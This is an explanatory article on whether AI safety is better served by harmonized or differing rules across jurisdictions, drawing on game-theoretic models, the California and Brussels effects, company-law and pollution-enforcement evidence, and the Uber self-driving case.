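# Regulatory diversity versus harmonization as a strategy for AI safety

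## What does it mean to harmonize AI rules or to let them differ?

AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and formal commitments that govern how developers build, test and release artificial intelligence. Many governments write such rules, each for its own *jurisdiction*, a territory with the power to make rules, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. *Regulatory diversity* means that jurisdictions apply different rules to the same activity. *Harmonization* means making the rules of several jurisdictions the same, in whole or in part. Both have advocates who defend them on grounds of cost, sovereignty and safety. The safety argument is separate from the other two, because a rule can be inexpensive to follow without preventing any harm.

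The choice matters most for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a few companies build these models and people nearly everywhere use them. Most governments are regulating models built in other countries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, the United States produced 64.5% of notable models in 2024 and China produced 24.2%.

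Harmonization is easy to confuse with centralization, which concerns who holds authority. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralization as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Trade is highly centralized under the World Trade Organization, while environmental treaties are much less so. Rules can converge without a central body when one government copies another, and a central body can leave a lot of room for local differences.

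### From identical rules to independence

Harmonization and diversity are the two ends of a range. According to the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC, New Zealand's government places the options on a spectrum from unilateral action through informal co-operation to full harmonization. In its guide *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise presents a continuum of tools that governments can combine.

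Suppose two fictional neighbouring countries, Arden and Brill, must decide on a rule that would require an independent auditor to test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it. Arden is cautious, while Brill is less worried and wants to attract data centres.

Under *identical rules*, both countries would have the same legal text, with the same audit, tests and consequence for a model that fails. Neither country could waive the audit or add a second one. One country can adopt the other's rule, the two can write one together, or both can refer to a rule from an international organisation. The OECD warns, though, that common rules rarely bring common enforcement. Brill could copy Arden's audit law word for word but hire too few inspectors to enforce it. In the EU, member states write the Union's directives into their own law and enforce them themselves,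 and enforcement can differ significantly from one authority to the next.

A *ceiling* is a common limit on how strict any jurisdiction's rules may be (in EU law, maximum harmonisation). Here the countries agree that neither may require more than one audit, so Arden cannot require a second even if it later decides that one is too few. A ceiling alone still allows Brill to require no audits. If the agreement also obliges both countries to require one audit, the result is identical rules.

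A *floor* is a common minimum that each jurisdiction may exceed (minimum harmonisation). Under a floor, both countries require at least one audit, and Arden can add a second audit or a waiting period. Floors can be easier to negotiate because a country with stronger law can keep it.

In the United States, the debate over floors and ceilings is about *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for the US Congress, lists conflict with a federal ceiling among the grounds for displacing state law. But a federal statute can also set a floor, displacing only weaker state laws. Representative Lori Trahan proposed this "floor preemption" in November 2026 for the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). State laws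 more protective than the bill would remain in force.

*Mutual recognition* is an agreement to accept another jurisdiction's approval of a product without adopting its rules. Arden keeps its outside audit, Brill keeps, say, a test in a government laboratory, and a model approved in either country can be sold in both. The danger for Arden is that developers will go to Brill for their certificate if Brill's test is easy to pass.

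Governments rarely go this far. Outside the EU and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, the OECD finds only a few specific cases, such as organic food traded between the EU and the United States. Most agreements recognise only the testers, so a laboratory in Brill could carry out Arden's audit under Arden's rules. Even these agreements work only where the rules are already similar and the regulators trust each other. AI probably does not meet those conditions yet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a field without standard evaluation methods, where outsiders struggle to verify or reproduce the evidence that a model is safe.

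Two countries can also accept the same test results while keeping different laws. For example, Arden and Brill could rely on the same auditor, but Arden could block a model that fails while Brill publishes the score and lets buyers decide. Chemicals regulators have a similar system called Mutual Acceptance of Data, in which countries recognise one another's test results. The OECD, which runs it, estimates that the system, together with some harmonised safety tools and policies, saves more than €309 million a year. More importantly for safety, participating countries can assess more chemicals than they could by working alone.

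Under full independence, Arden requires the audit, Brill does not, and neither consults the other. A developer could release a model in Brill without an audit. Arden can still write its audit as a *market-access rule*, one that binds anyone who sells in a jurisdiction, wherever the product was made. A developer in Brill would then need the audit to sell in Arden. How much this achieves depends on how much the developer wants to sell there, and on whether the danger comes from models sold in Arden, since a model never sold there can still harm people who live there.

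The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* reports that governments in other fields have been shifting from complete harmonization to more flexible options such as mutual recognition. It adds that governments choose among the options without clearly understanding their benefits, their costs or what makes them succeed.

### Goals, duties and methods

Rules can also match in one layer, such as the goal, the legal duty or the technical method, and differ in another. The goal of the invented audit is that no model capable of helping an amateur build a weapon reaches the public. The legal duty is to obtain the audit before release. The technical method includes which tests the auditor runs, how much access the auditor gets, and what score counts as a failure. Deciding which models the duty covers is also a technical choice. Some legislators make it with a *compute threshold*, an amount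 of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Jurisdictions seem to agree more on the goals of AI rules than on the methods. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IRSG report on AI in financial services* (2026), the International Regulatory Strategy Group mapped AI rules in financial services and found that most frameworks aligned on principles such as transparency, robustness and accountability but diverged significantly in their more detailed requirements. In the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI*, Robert Dickens, a lawyer at White & Case, similarly describes "very substantial inconsistencies" between new AI laws in general, with some core principles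 starting to emerge. These are only one survey of one sector and one practitioner's impression, but they fit what *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reports about safety rules, where some jurisdictions emphasise capability thresholds, others control over access to models, and others human oversight.

A person can, without contradiction, want rules to be the same in one layer and different in another. Someone might favour common tests but let each country decide how to respond to a bad result, roughly as with chemicals. Someone else might want every country to require an audit but hope that auditors use different tests, so that they don't all share the same blind spots.

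### Uniformity and strictness

Whether rules are the same and whether they demand much are different questions, and much of the debate runs them together. The audit rule can land in any of four places:

| | Uniform | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | Every country requires the audit and blocks a model that fails it | Arden requires the audit, Brill requires a licence and government tests, and each blocks dangerous models in its own way |
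| **Weak** | Every country asks only for a published safety statement, and none may ask for more | Arden asks for a statement, Brill invites voluntary pledges, other countries ask for nothing |

Harmonization can give every jurisdiction the same strict rules (top left), which is what people tend to picture, or leave them all with few rules (bottom left). The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, is an example of the first. The OECD credits it with cutting global consumption of the controlled substances by more than 97%. The US Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is an example of the second. Congress reduced federal regulation of airline rates, routes and services, and also stopped the states from filling the gap. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the act with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which had a far wider scope. If the Senate had not rejected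 the moratorium in July 2025, the states would have become more uniform mainly by having fewer AI rules. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) analyses this episode.

People who want a national AI law can still disagree about how strict it should be. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington in December 2026 where Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said the real question was whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also wanted Congress to lead, but by matching the strongest protections that any state has adopted. The White House had asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress could pass a national law that at least one of the three would strongly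 oppose.

In practice, how uniform AI rules are and how strict they are affect each other. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between breadth (how many countries join) and depth (how much the agreement demands of them). The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change chose a structure with few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. If a common AI rule needs the consent of the countries with the leading developers, it may likewise have to be weak for all of them to adopt it. This bargaining problem gives no reason to think that rules left to vary would be stricter.

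### Who makes AI rules at the end of 2026

The European Union has its AI Act, in force since 2024, and a voluntary Code of Practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with it. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of that name. The United States has no federal statute overriding state AI laws, and Broadband Breakfast cites a CCIA count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. California's SB 53, which requires incident reporting and transparency about safety practices, bears most directly on frontier models. China issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025, which Bengio and colleagues class as non-binding guidance. Developers also write their own policies, called *safety frameworks*, on which dangerous capabilities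 they test for and what they do when they find them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish one, and twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025. The frameworks cover similar risks but set different thresholds and testing intervals, so developers under the same law can follow quite different rules.

### Three claims about safety

One claim is that differing rules weaken safety. Developers may engage in *regulatory arbitrage*, moving or restructuring an activity so that a weaker rule applies to it. Governments competing for the same developers may then weaken their rules one after another, a *race to the bottom*. A weak rule can also hurt people who don't live under it, through *spillover*, the harm or benefit that one jurisdiction's choice causes in others. Spillover is worst with a *weakest-link risk*, where everyone is only as safe as the least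 careful jurisdiction. A freely downloadable model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would pose such a risk. The claim depends on developers being willing to move and on governments caring enough to respond. A developer that needs Arden's customers gains little by moving to Brill.

Another claim is that governments can learn from each other's rules when those rules differ. If Arden audits models and Brill does not, other governments can compare the results and copy whichever approach worked. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made this case on the Washington panel that Keith covered, calling the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to a 1932 Supreme Court opinion. But someone has to measure the outcomes, and each government is tempted to *free-ride*, which means waiting for others to take on the burden of experimenting and then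 copying the result. For AI, most of the results are not yet known. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the new legal requirements were too recent for anyone to say in detail how they affect risk.

Opponents of a single rulebook also claim that it can lead every jurisdiction to make the same mistake at once, which is called a *common error*. The mistake can then persist through *lock-in*, where a rule stays in place because it has become hard to change, whether or not it is still good. Cihon and colleagues argue that a decentralised system fails this badly only if all its parts fail together. That is true, but governments can copy one another's mistakes without a formal agreement, so different rulebooks protect against common error only to the extent that governments make their decisions independently.

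The ozone treaty can be used to argue for or against harmonization. It encouraged countries to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues present this as a cost of fragmentation, since no body had the authority to resolve the conflict between separate environmental treaties. It could equally be an example of common error, because the treaty encouraged all the countries that followed it to adopt the same flawed substitute, and the correction took decades.

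All three claims could be true at once, and the *International AI Safety Report* comes close to treating them that way. Bengio and colleagues write that without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with cross-border harms, regulatory arbitrage and governments' uneven capacity to regulate. Incompatible national standards can also fragment markets or make safety measures less effective, so safety can suffer even without a race to the bottom.

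Coordination also has drawbacks on their account, because it constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with rules, and leaves countries less able to fit rules to their own institutions and culture. It can also take a very long time. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months to complete the trade round that opened in 1986. The best AI systems, by contrast, improve significantly from month to month.

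That list of drawbacks leaves out the risk that regulators all make the same mistake, although Bengio and colleagues describe the same pattern in AI models, where a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it. They also warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, and that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. They don't estimate how large any of these drawbacks are, or say where coordination is necessary and what form it should take.

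## How could differing rules lead to weaker safety everywhere?

Differing rules could weaken safety everywhere because developers can move to wherever the rules are weakest. Governments want those developers for the investment, jobs and influence they bring, and part of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people in other countries. Each government would therefore have a reason to weaken its own rules, and all of them could end up less safe than if they had stayed strict.

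Whether the first three steps lead to weaker safety depends on how much a developer gains by moving, how much a government gains by attracting it, and how much of the resulting harm falls on that government's own citizens. Almost any company can move some of its operations and almost every government wants investment, yet plenty of countries still have strict food safety laws.

### What a developer can move

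Take Arden and Brill again, and suppose that a developer in Arden wants to avoid the audit that Brill doesn't require.

A company could move its legal seat. Inside the United States this is mostly paperwork, because a company can incorporate in a state where it has no offices. Moving a seat between countries is harder. In *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, a legal analysis of how governments compete over AI rules, Smuha (2021) points out that the ease of the move depends on the laws of both countries.

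The developer could also train its model in Brill by renting computing capacity there while its staff stay in Arden. Frontier training needs data centres that use a great deal of electricity, but the developer would not have to move one. If Arden's rule covers only training inside Arden, moving a single training run is enough to escape it.

Testing is even easier to move, since researchers can test a model over a network from anywhere. If Arden required developers to report alarming results, a developer might run the riskiest tests through a subsidiary in Brill. It could also release the model first in Brill, or only there. If it published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model, people in Arden could still download them.

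Arden's banks and hospitals won't move to Brill to use an unaudited model, so a market-access rule still applies to any developer who wants to sell to them. But Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes companies that operate in permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries. A developer in Brill could sell its model to a local software firm, which builds it into a product for sale in Arden. Arden's audit requirement would then apply to the model only if it covered a product's components as well as the product itself.

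Smuha judges that the cost of moving AI talent, capital and infrastructure is probably not negligible, because AI services need energy, AI-equipped products need factories, and immigration rules are tightening. That is a good reason to doubt that a whole company will leave to avoid one audit, but a weaker reason to doubt that a developer will put its next training run or data centre somewhere else.

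### What a government stands to gain

The same question arose decades earlier over pollution control, and political scientists have studied it closely. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, takes from Kathryn Harrison the idea that a government's response to a company's threat to leave depends on whether the threat is credible, how much the departure would hurt, and how politically damaging it would be to weaken the rule.

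A developer's threat to leave is more believable when a rule slows its work than when the rule only adds an expense. Pollution controls are usually a modest expense next to a factory's other costs, and an audit fee is probably small next to the cost of training a frontier model. A delay of several months could matter far more, because a rival may release a better model in the meantime.

However, a government can't easily tell whether a company's threat to move is real or a bluff, and it may give way to either. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, a study of survey answers from American environmental officials, found that they are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. That concern alone could start a race to the bottom, even if no company moves.

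A company's departure is likely to do more damage in AI than in most industries, because so few companies build frontier models. A state that loses one of its forty chemical plants keeps most of its industry, but a country whose only frontier developer leaves loses its whole frontier industry and probably some of its influence over how others develop the technology.

Voters can discourage politicians from weakening rules. In the American National Election Study, people placed themselves on a scale from 1, for much tougher environmental regulation of business, to 7, for the view that regulation is already too great a burden. Konisky reports that the average answer between 1996 and 2000 was 3.23, slightly on the tougher side. Politicians who weaken a popular rule to please an investor can lose votes, but only if voters notice, and a technical change to a testing requirement is easy to miss.

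### How much of the harm falls abroad

Smuha starts from the premise that a country has a strong reason to fix its own weak rule if it suffers all the resulting harm, then lists exceptions. A country may build systems only for use abroad, such as tools for cyberattacks or meddling in foreign elections. It may not regard the result as harmful, as when it cares less about privacy than its neighbours do. Or it may not have noticed the harm, especially if the damage takes years to appear.

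Evidence from air pollution suggests that borders affect where harmful activity goes. *Downwind and Out*, a study of American power plants, finds that major polluters are strategically sited to reduce exposure within their home county or state, with the wind carrying the smoke to voters elsewhere.

The share of an AI system's harm that falls on its home country varies widely with the type of harm. A faulty hiring tool used by local employers mostly hurts local applicants. A model that helps criminals write malware can hurt people in any country, and the country that failed to regulate it may suffer only a small fraction of the harm.

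### A game between two countries

A simple game makes the argument precise. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate anything about real AI policy.

Two countries, Arden and Brill, each choose a strict rule or a lax one. If only one is lax, business worth 6 moves to it from the strict country. Each lax rule also causes harm worth 10, of which a share *s* falls on the country that chose the rule and the rest falls on its neighbour. If both countries are strict, no business moves, no one is harmed, and each country scores 0.

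Suppose Brill is strict. Arden scores 0 if it is also strict. If it relaxes, it gains 6 in business and suffers 10*s* in harm, for a score of 6 − 10*s*. Arden does better by relaxing if *s* is below 0.6.

Now suppose Brill is lax. If Arden stays strict, it loses business worth 6 and suffers the part of Brill's harm that crosses the border, 10(1 − *s*), so it scores −16 + 10*s*. If Arden relaxes too, no business moves, but it suffers 10*s* from its own rule and 10(1 − *s*) from Brill's, so it scores −10. Relaxing is better if −10 is greater than −16 + 10*s*, which again means *s* is below 0.6.

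So if less than 60% of the harm from relaxing Arden's rules falls on Arden, it scores higher by relaxing them, whatever Brill does. Brill faces the same choice, so both relax their rules and score −10, instead of the 0 they would each have scored if neither had.

A market-access rule reduces the business Brill can win by relaxing its rules, because developers still need the audit to sell in Arden. If such rules in both countries halve the gain from 6 to 3, relaxing beside a strict neighbour scores 3 − 10*s*, and staying strict beside a lax one scores −13 + 10*s*. A country then does better by relaxing only if *s* is below 0.3, whether its neighbour is strict or lax.

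The table gives the scores when 40% of the harm stays at home (*s* = 0.4).

| Arden's rule | Brill's rule | Arden, Brill (no market-access rule) | Arden, Brill (with market-access rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Lax | Strict | 2, −12 | −1, −9 |
| Strict | Lax | −12, 2 | −9, −1 |
| Lax | Lax | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Market-access rules change each country's better choice from relaxing its safety rules to staying strict, even if its neighbour is lax and the two have no treaty. But they protect less when harm spreads widely. If a harm spread evenly over ten similar countries, the country that caused it would bear only a tenth of it (a home share of 0.1), and market-access rules would have to remove more than five-sixths of the gain from relaxing before staying strict became the better choice.

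Countries can race to relax their rules even when none of the harm falls abroad. Both would relax them if the business were worth 12 instead of 6. A government may also underestimate the danger. If it believes the harm is 5 when it is really 10, it will relax its rules to win business worth 6. This second case seems to me more worrying for AI, because nobody has reliable estimates of the harm.

The game also leaves out the fact that governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that relaxes its rules today can expect its neighbour to relax its own in response. With *s* at 0.4 and no market-access rules, Arden would gain 2 in the first round, then lose 10 in every later round once Brill had relaxed as well. Arden would therefore keep its rules strict as long as it gave each round at least a sixth of the weight of the one before. That depends on Brill noticing quickly and on Arden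 being unable to turn one round's head start into a permanent lead.

The game also assumes that lax rules only move business between countries. If they instead let developers in each country build new products worth 12, both countries would end up better off, with a payoff of 2 each, although the harm would be as large as before. Legal scholars have disagreed about this in environmental law. Engel describes a traditional camp that models competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma (a game like this one) and a newer camp that regards the competition as efficient. She objects that the newer camp has little evidence for its view.

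Competition can even make rules too strict. Swire calls "not in my back yard" politics the race to the bottom in reverse, because everyone wants the benefits of a waste site or power plant, but each community wants it built somewhere else.

### When strict rules spread instead

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules spread from large markets to other places, which he called the California effect. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers built cars that met the limits so they could sell there. Other states could then adopt California's standard, and manufacturers had less reason to resist because they already knew how to meet it.

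Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, developed the idea for the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that a jurisdiction can set global standards if it has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. It must also regulate something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to make one version of a product than several. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how governments and companies behave strategically over AI rules, give the example of Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it.

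Smuha explains how a company's decision to comply with one country's rule can lead to a law in another. Suppose a hypothetical country, Arden, adopts a strict rule. Exporters in another country, Brill, must meet it to sell in Arden, while Brill's purely domestic companies avoid the expense. This puts the exporters at a disadvantage at home, so they lobby Brill to impose the same rule on everyone. Brill then copies Arden, whose companies have had longer to adapt. Smuha's main example is the EU's data protection law, which several other countries have imitated. She adds that the argument requires a large market that is open to foreign trade.

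Trade may have had a similar effect on car exhaust standards abroad. Saikawa notes in *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* that mixed findings have led researchers to question the conventional view that globalization weakens environmental policy. Some of them argue that developed countries are racing to the top.

Whether the same happens with AI depends a lot on what the rule regulates. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer would rather do it once, so a rule about training could shape the model that everyone uses. A rule about what a chatbot may answer is much easier to confine to one country, because the developer can filter answers for users there. A published safety report is useful everywhere, since people in Brill can read what Arden made the developer disclose. But if Arden blocks a model that fails its audit, the developer can still sell that model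 in Brill.

Developers can also avoid the strict market or delay launching there. Lancieri and colleagues point to Meta and Apple, which delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Another powerful government may also push companies away from the strict market's rules. And access to a strict market is no incentive for a developer that never wanted to sell there, even if its model causes harm across the border.

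### Evidence from company law and pollution control

American company law is a good place to study regulatory competition because companies can easily choose which state's law applies to them. A company can operate in Ohio but incorporate in Delaware, and Delaware law will govern disputes between its managers and shareholders. Delaware collects fees in return. In 1974 William Cary argued that this competition was a race for the bottom in protecting shareholders from abuse by managers. Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that competition between states gives shareholders what they want, and so produces a race to the top. Ahdieh (2012) traces the long argument that followed.

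Winter's reply relies on investors to discipline managers. If Delaware let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, and managers would have a reason to incorporate elsewhere. This argument applies poorly to AI safety because the victim of a cyberattack, unlike an investor who can refuse to buy shares, never chose to deal with the company whose model made the attack possible.

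The competition has become fiercer lately. Texas and Nevada changed their company laws to attract corporations, and Delaware quickly amended its own in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nevada Reincorporation Trend Tied to Amended Code* (2025). Daily Journal's *Delaware fights to keep its corporate crown* (2026) describes Delaware's amendment as a law to limit shareholders' access to corporate information. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts another twelve large public companies that left Delaware in the first half of 2026, most of them for Texas.

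Still, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (2026) reports that 2025 appears to have been one of Delaware's best years for new incorporations. The threat of companies leaving may have been exaggerated, or the new law may have persuaded them to stay. Either way, Delaware changed its rules to suit the companies that might leave, as the race argument predicts. The number of incorporations doesn't show whether shareholders are worse off.

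Freedom to choose a jurisdiction is also not enough to produce a dominant state like Delaware. Romano, a specialist in the market for company law, observes that other federal systems have company law too, but none has an equivalent state.

Pollution is a better comparison for AI, because much of the harm falls on outsiders. Early research found little evidence that environmental rules influenced where companies invested, but later studies, which Konisky reviews, found that they do. The later findings support the premise that companies move in response to rules, but they don't show how governments respond.

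In a race to the bottom, a state that is stricter than its rivals should relax its rules, while a laxer state should ignore them. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found this pattern in the enforcement of surface-mining rules. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than that of their competitors, but didn't respond significantly when their competitors were stricter.

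Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) is a broader study. It examines how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste each year from 1985 to 2000, and tests whether each state reacted to the states it competed with for investment. States clearly did react, but not in the one-sided way that Woods found. In his dissertation, Konisky reports that some states weakened enforcement under competition and others strengthened it.

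Other researchers found that stricter states pulled other states' standards up. Konisky describes a 2002 study by Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet, who used manufacturers' spending on pollution control to measure how strict each state was. States responded to changes in states that had started out stricter, but not to changes in laxer ones. Arik Levinson found no convincing evidence that competition between states intensified in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave them more control over environmental policy.

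In his susceptibility paper, Konisky tries to explain the disagreement. If competition weakens rules, it should weaken them most in states with small or slow-growing economies, mobile industries and a lot of polluting industry. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest. In several of his tests, the only states that reacted to their rivals were those that should have been least vulnerable.

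Together, these studies make an automatic race to the bottom seem unlikely, at least in the United States. But federal pollution laws apply in every state, so the states were competing over how firmly to enforce common rules. Frontier AI has no worldwide equivalent of those laws, so the results may understate how far governments would weaken safety rules without a common standard.

Jurisdictions can still compete to keep regulation light when they share a minimum standard. Many states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to regulate emissions more strictly than federal law requires, so the federal minimum becomes the state's maximum. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, compared when states adopted these laws and how broad they were, and found that economic competition between states drove their spread.

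### Arbitrage or fragmentation

Lancieri and colleagues model regulation as a sequence of moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can respond to stronger enforcement by leaving the market. The country may end up with no rule, a rule that companies obey, a rule that only some obey, or a rule and fewer companies.

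Their journal article, *AI regulation* (2025), presents the international version as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If Arden tolerates evasion, unaudited models get in. If it closes every gap, developers must make a special version for Arden or stay away, and if many countries do the same, the world market fragments. Fragmentation is mainly an economic cost, but it can also affect safety, since a developer with five versions of a model has to test all of them.

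Lancieri and colleagues see four possible global outcomes. They don't rank them by safety, but each has fairly clear implications for it.

| Outcome | How governments and companies get there | Likely consequence for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep their own rules and accept some evasion | Protection at home, with gaps where harm crosses borders |
| International harmonization | Differences become costly enough for governments to agree on common rules | Fewer places to escape to, but only as much protection as the agreement contains |
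| Unilateral imposition | Companies follow one powerful market's strict rule everywhere | Higher standards abroad, for as long as companies want that market |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own systems whatever the cost | Strong control inside each market, little influence over models elsewhere |

Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to the last row, which they call strategic fragmentation. Governments would protect their independence over computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate when it benefits them, probably in blocs of friendly countries. They consider a worldwide agreement or a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, because AI is too entangled with geopolitical rivalry and industrial policy.

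Their most useful addition to the race argument is regulatory capture, in which companies gain enough influence over a regulator to get the rules or enforcement they want. A developer that can rewrite Arden's rule doesn't need to move to Brill. Captured governments could even harmonize by all adopting the weak rule the industry prefers. The result would be the same as a race to the bottom, but without competition between governments.

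Smuha is more hopeful about competition between governments, but only under demanding conditions. The idea that such competition improves policy goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 imagined residents choosing among towns as shoppers choose among products. For this to work between countries, governments must be free to set their own rules and able to change them quickly, everyone must know how well the rules perform, companies must be able to move cheaply, and the rules must do little harm abroad. Smuha doubts that AI meets these conditions, partly because information about the rules is hard to interpret and the EU needs cooperation among 27 member states to revise a law. Moving is also expensive for companies, but that slows a harmful race as much as a beneficial one.

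In 2021 she thought governments were competing mainly to write AI rules that they hoped others would follow. She attributed this partly to customers preferring AI they can trust. That preference gives companies a reason to avoid failures that customers can see, but much less reason to prevent rare disasters that mostly hurt other people. She also saw the rivalry continuing inside international standards bodies, where each power promotes the standard its own companies already meet.

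Smuha recommends mixing competition and cooperation ("co-opetition"), with common rules where unregulated AI would cause harm across borders and more freedom elsewhere. An agreement could keep countries out of a race, though she too warns that it may have to be weak for everyone to accept it. Governments also need a reason to keep the agreement. In the game where 40% of the harm falls at home and there are no market-access rules, a country gains 2 by breaking an agreement to stay strict, so the agreement holds only if the country expects to lose more than 2 by breaking it.

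## Has competition between governments weakened AI rules so far?

There is good evidence that AI companies seek out weaker rules, but little evidence that governments have weakened their rules to attract or keep them. To count as a race to the bottom, a case should meet three conditions: a developer moves or credibly threatens to, a government eases its rule for that reason, and people end up less safe. If a developer moves but no government eases a rule in response, the case is only regulatory arbitrage.

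The government's motive is the hardest part to establish, because governments ease rules for many reasons. Companies lobby and sue, national governments pressure states, and legislators sometimes decide they wrote a bad law.

| Case | Did a developer move or threaten to? | Did a government ease its rule for that reason? | Did safety suffer? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars, 2016–2018 | Yes | No | Probably, though it's unclear how much | Arbitrage |
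| Rented AI chips, 2023–2026 | Yes, by renting abroad | No, the US tightened its rule | Unclear | Arbitrage |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024–2026 | Companies warned of damage to the state's economy | Partly, at most | Residents lost protections that had not yet started | Race not shown |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | No sign that it mattered | No, the states added rules | No sign of it | Neither |
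| Rivalry between the US and China | Largely beside the point | Officials cite the rival, but have other motives too | Not measured | Some signs of a race |

### Uber's move to Arizona

The clearest early case involves self-driving cars. California had required a permit to test them on public roads since 2014. Anthony Levandowski, a vice president at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, spent months in 2016 telling the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the rules didn't apply to his company, according to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months Before Launching Self-Driving*. Uber argued that the permit rules were meant for fully autonomous vehicles, while its own cars were closer to ones with driver-assistance features (Reed, 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*).

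On December 14, 2016, Uber offered San Francisco customers rides in self-driving cars without a permit. The California DMV objected the same day, in a letter that Etopia News (2016) reprinted. Uber had said the service would help it improve its technology in real-world conditions, and the DMV replied that this was clearly testing.

Two days later Levandowski told reporters that the cars would stay on the road, as Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016) reported. In response, the California Attorney General's *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber* (2016) demanded that Uber remove the cars until it had the permit that 20 other companies had obtained. On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber vehicles. In the press release, which Etopia News also reprinted, the department invited Uber to apply for a permit and said it could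 issue one in less than 72 hours.

Uber sent the cars to Arizona instead, where the governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, later reported that an August 2015 executive order required someone inside or outside the car to be able to direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to submit an application to test in the state.

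On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going.

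The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system Volvo had installed. The operator was supposed to be the last safeguard, but she had spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

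The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, and listed the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the application before any testing.

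California's permit rule, which Uber escaped by moving to another state, might not have saved the woman who died there. As the NTSB describes it, the permit required trained operators who actively monitored the car, earlier testing in controlled conditions, and reports of crashes and of every time the self-driving system disengaged. The NTSB doesn't list a second operator among the conditions. The investigators also noted that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state testing rules improved safety, and that critics thought having to report disengagements might lead developers to keep a system running when it should hand over control. A regulator reviewing an application from Uber could have asked about its single operator and disabled brakes, but might not have.

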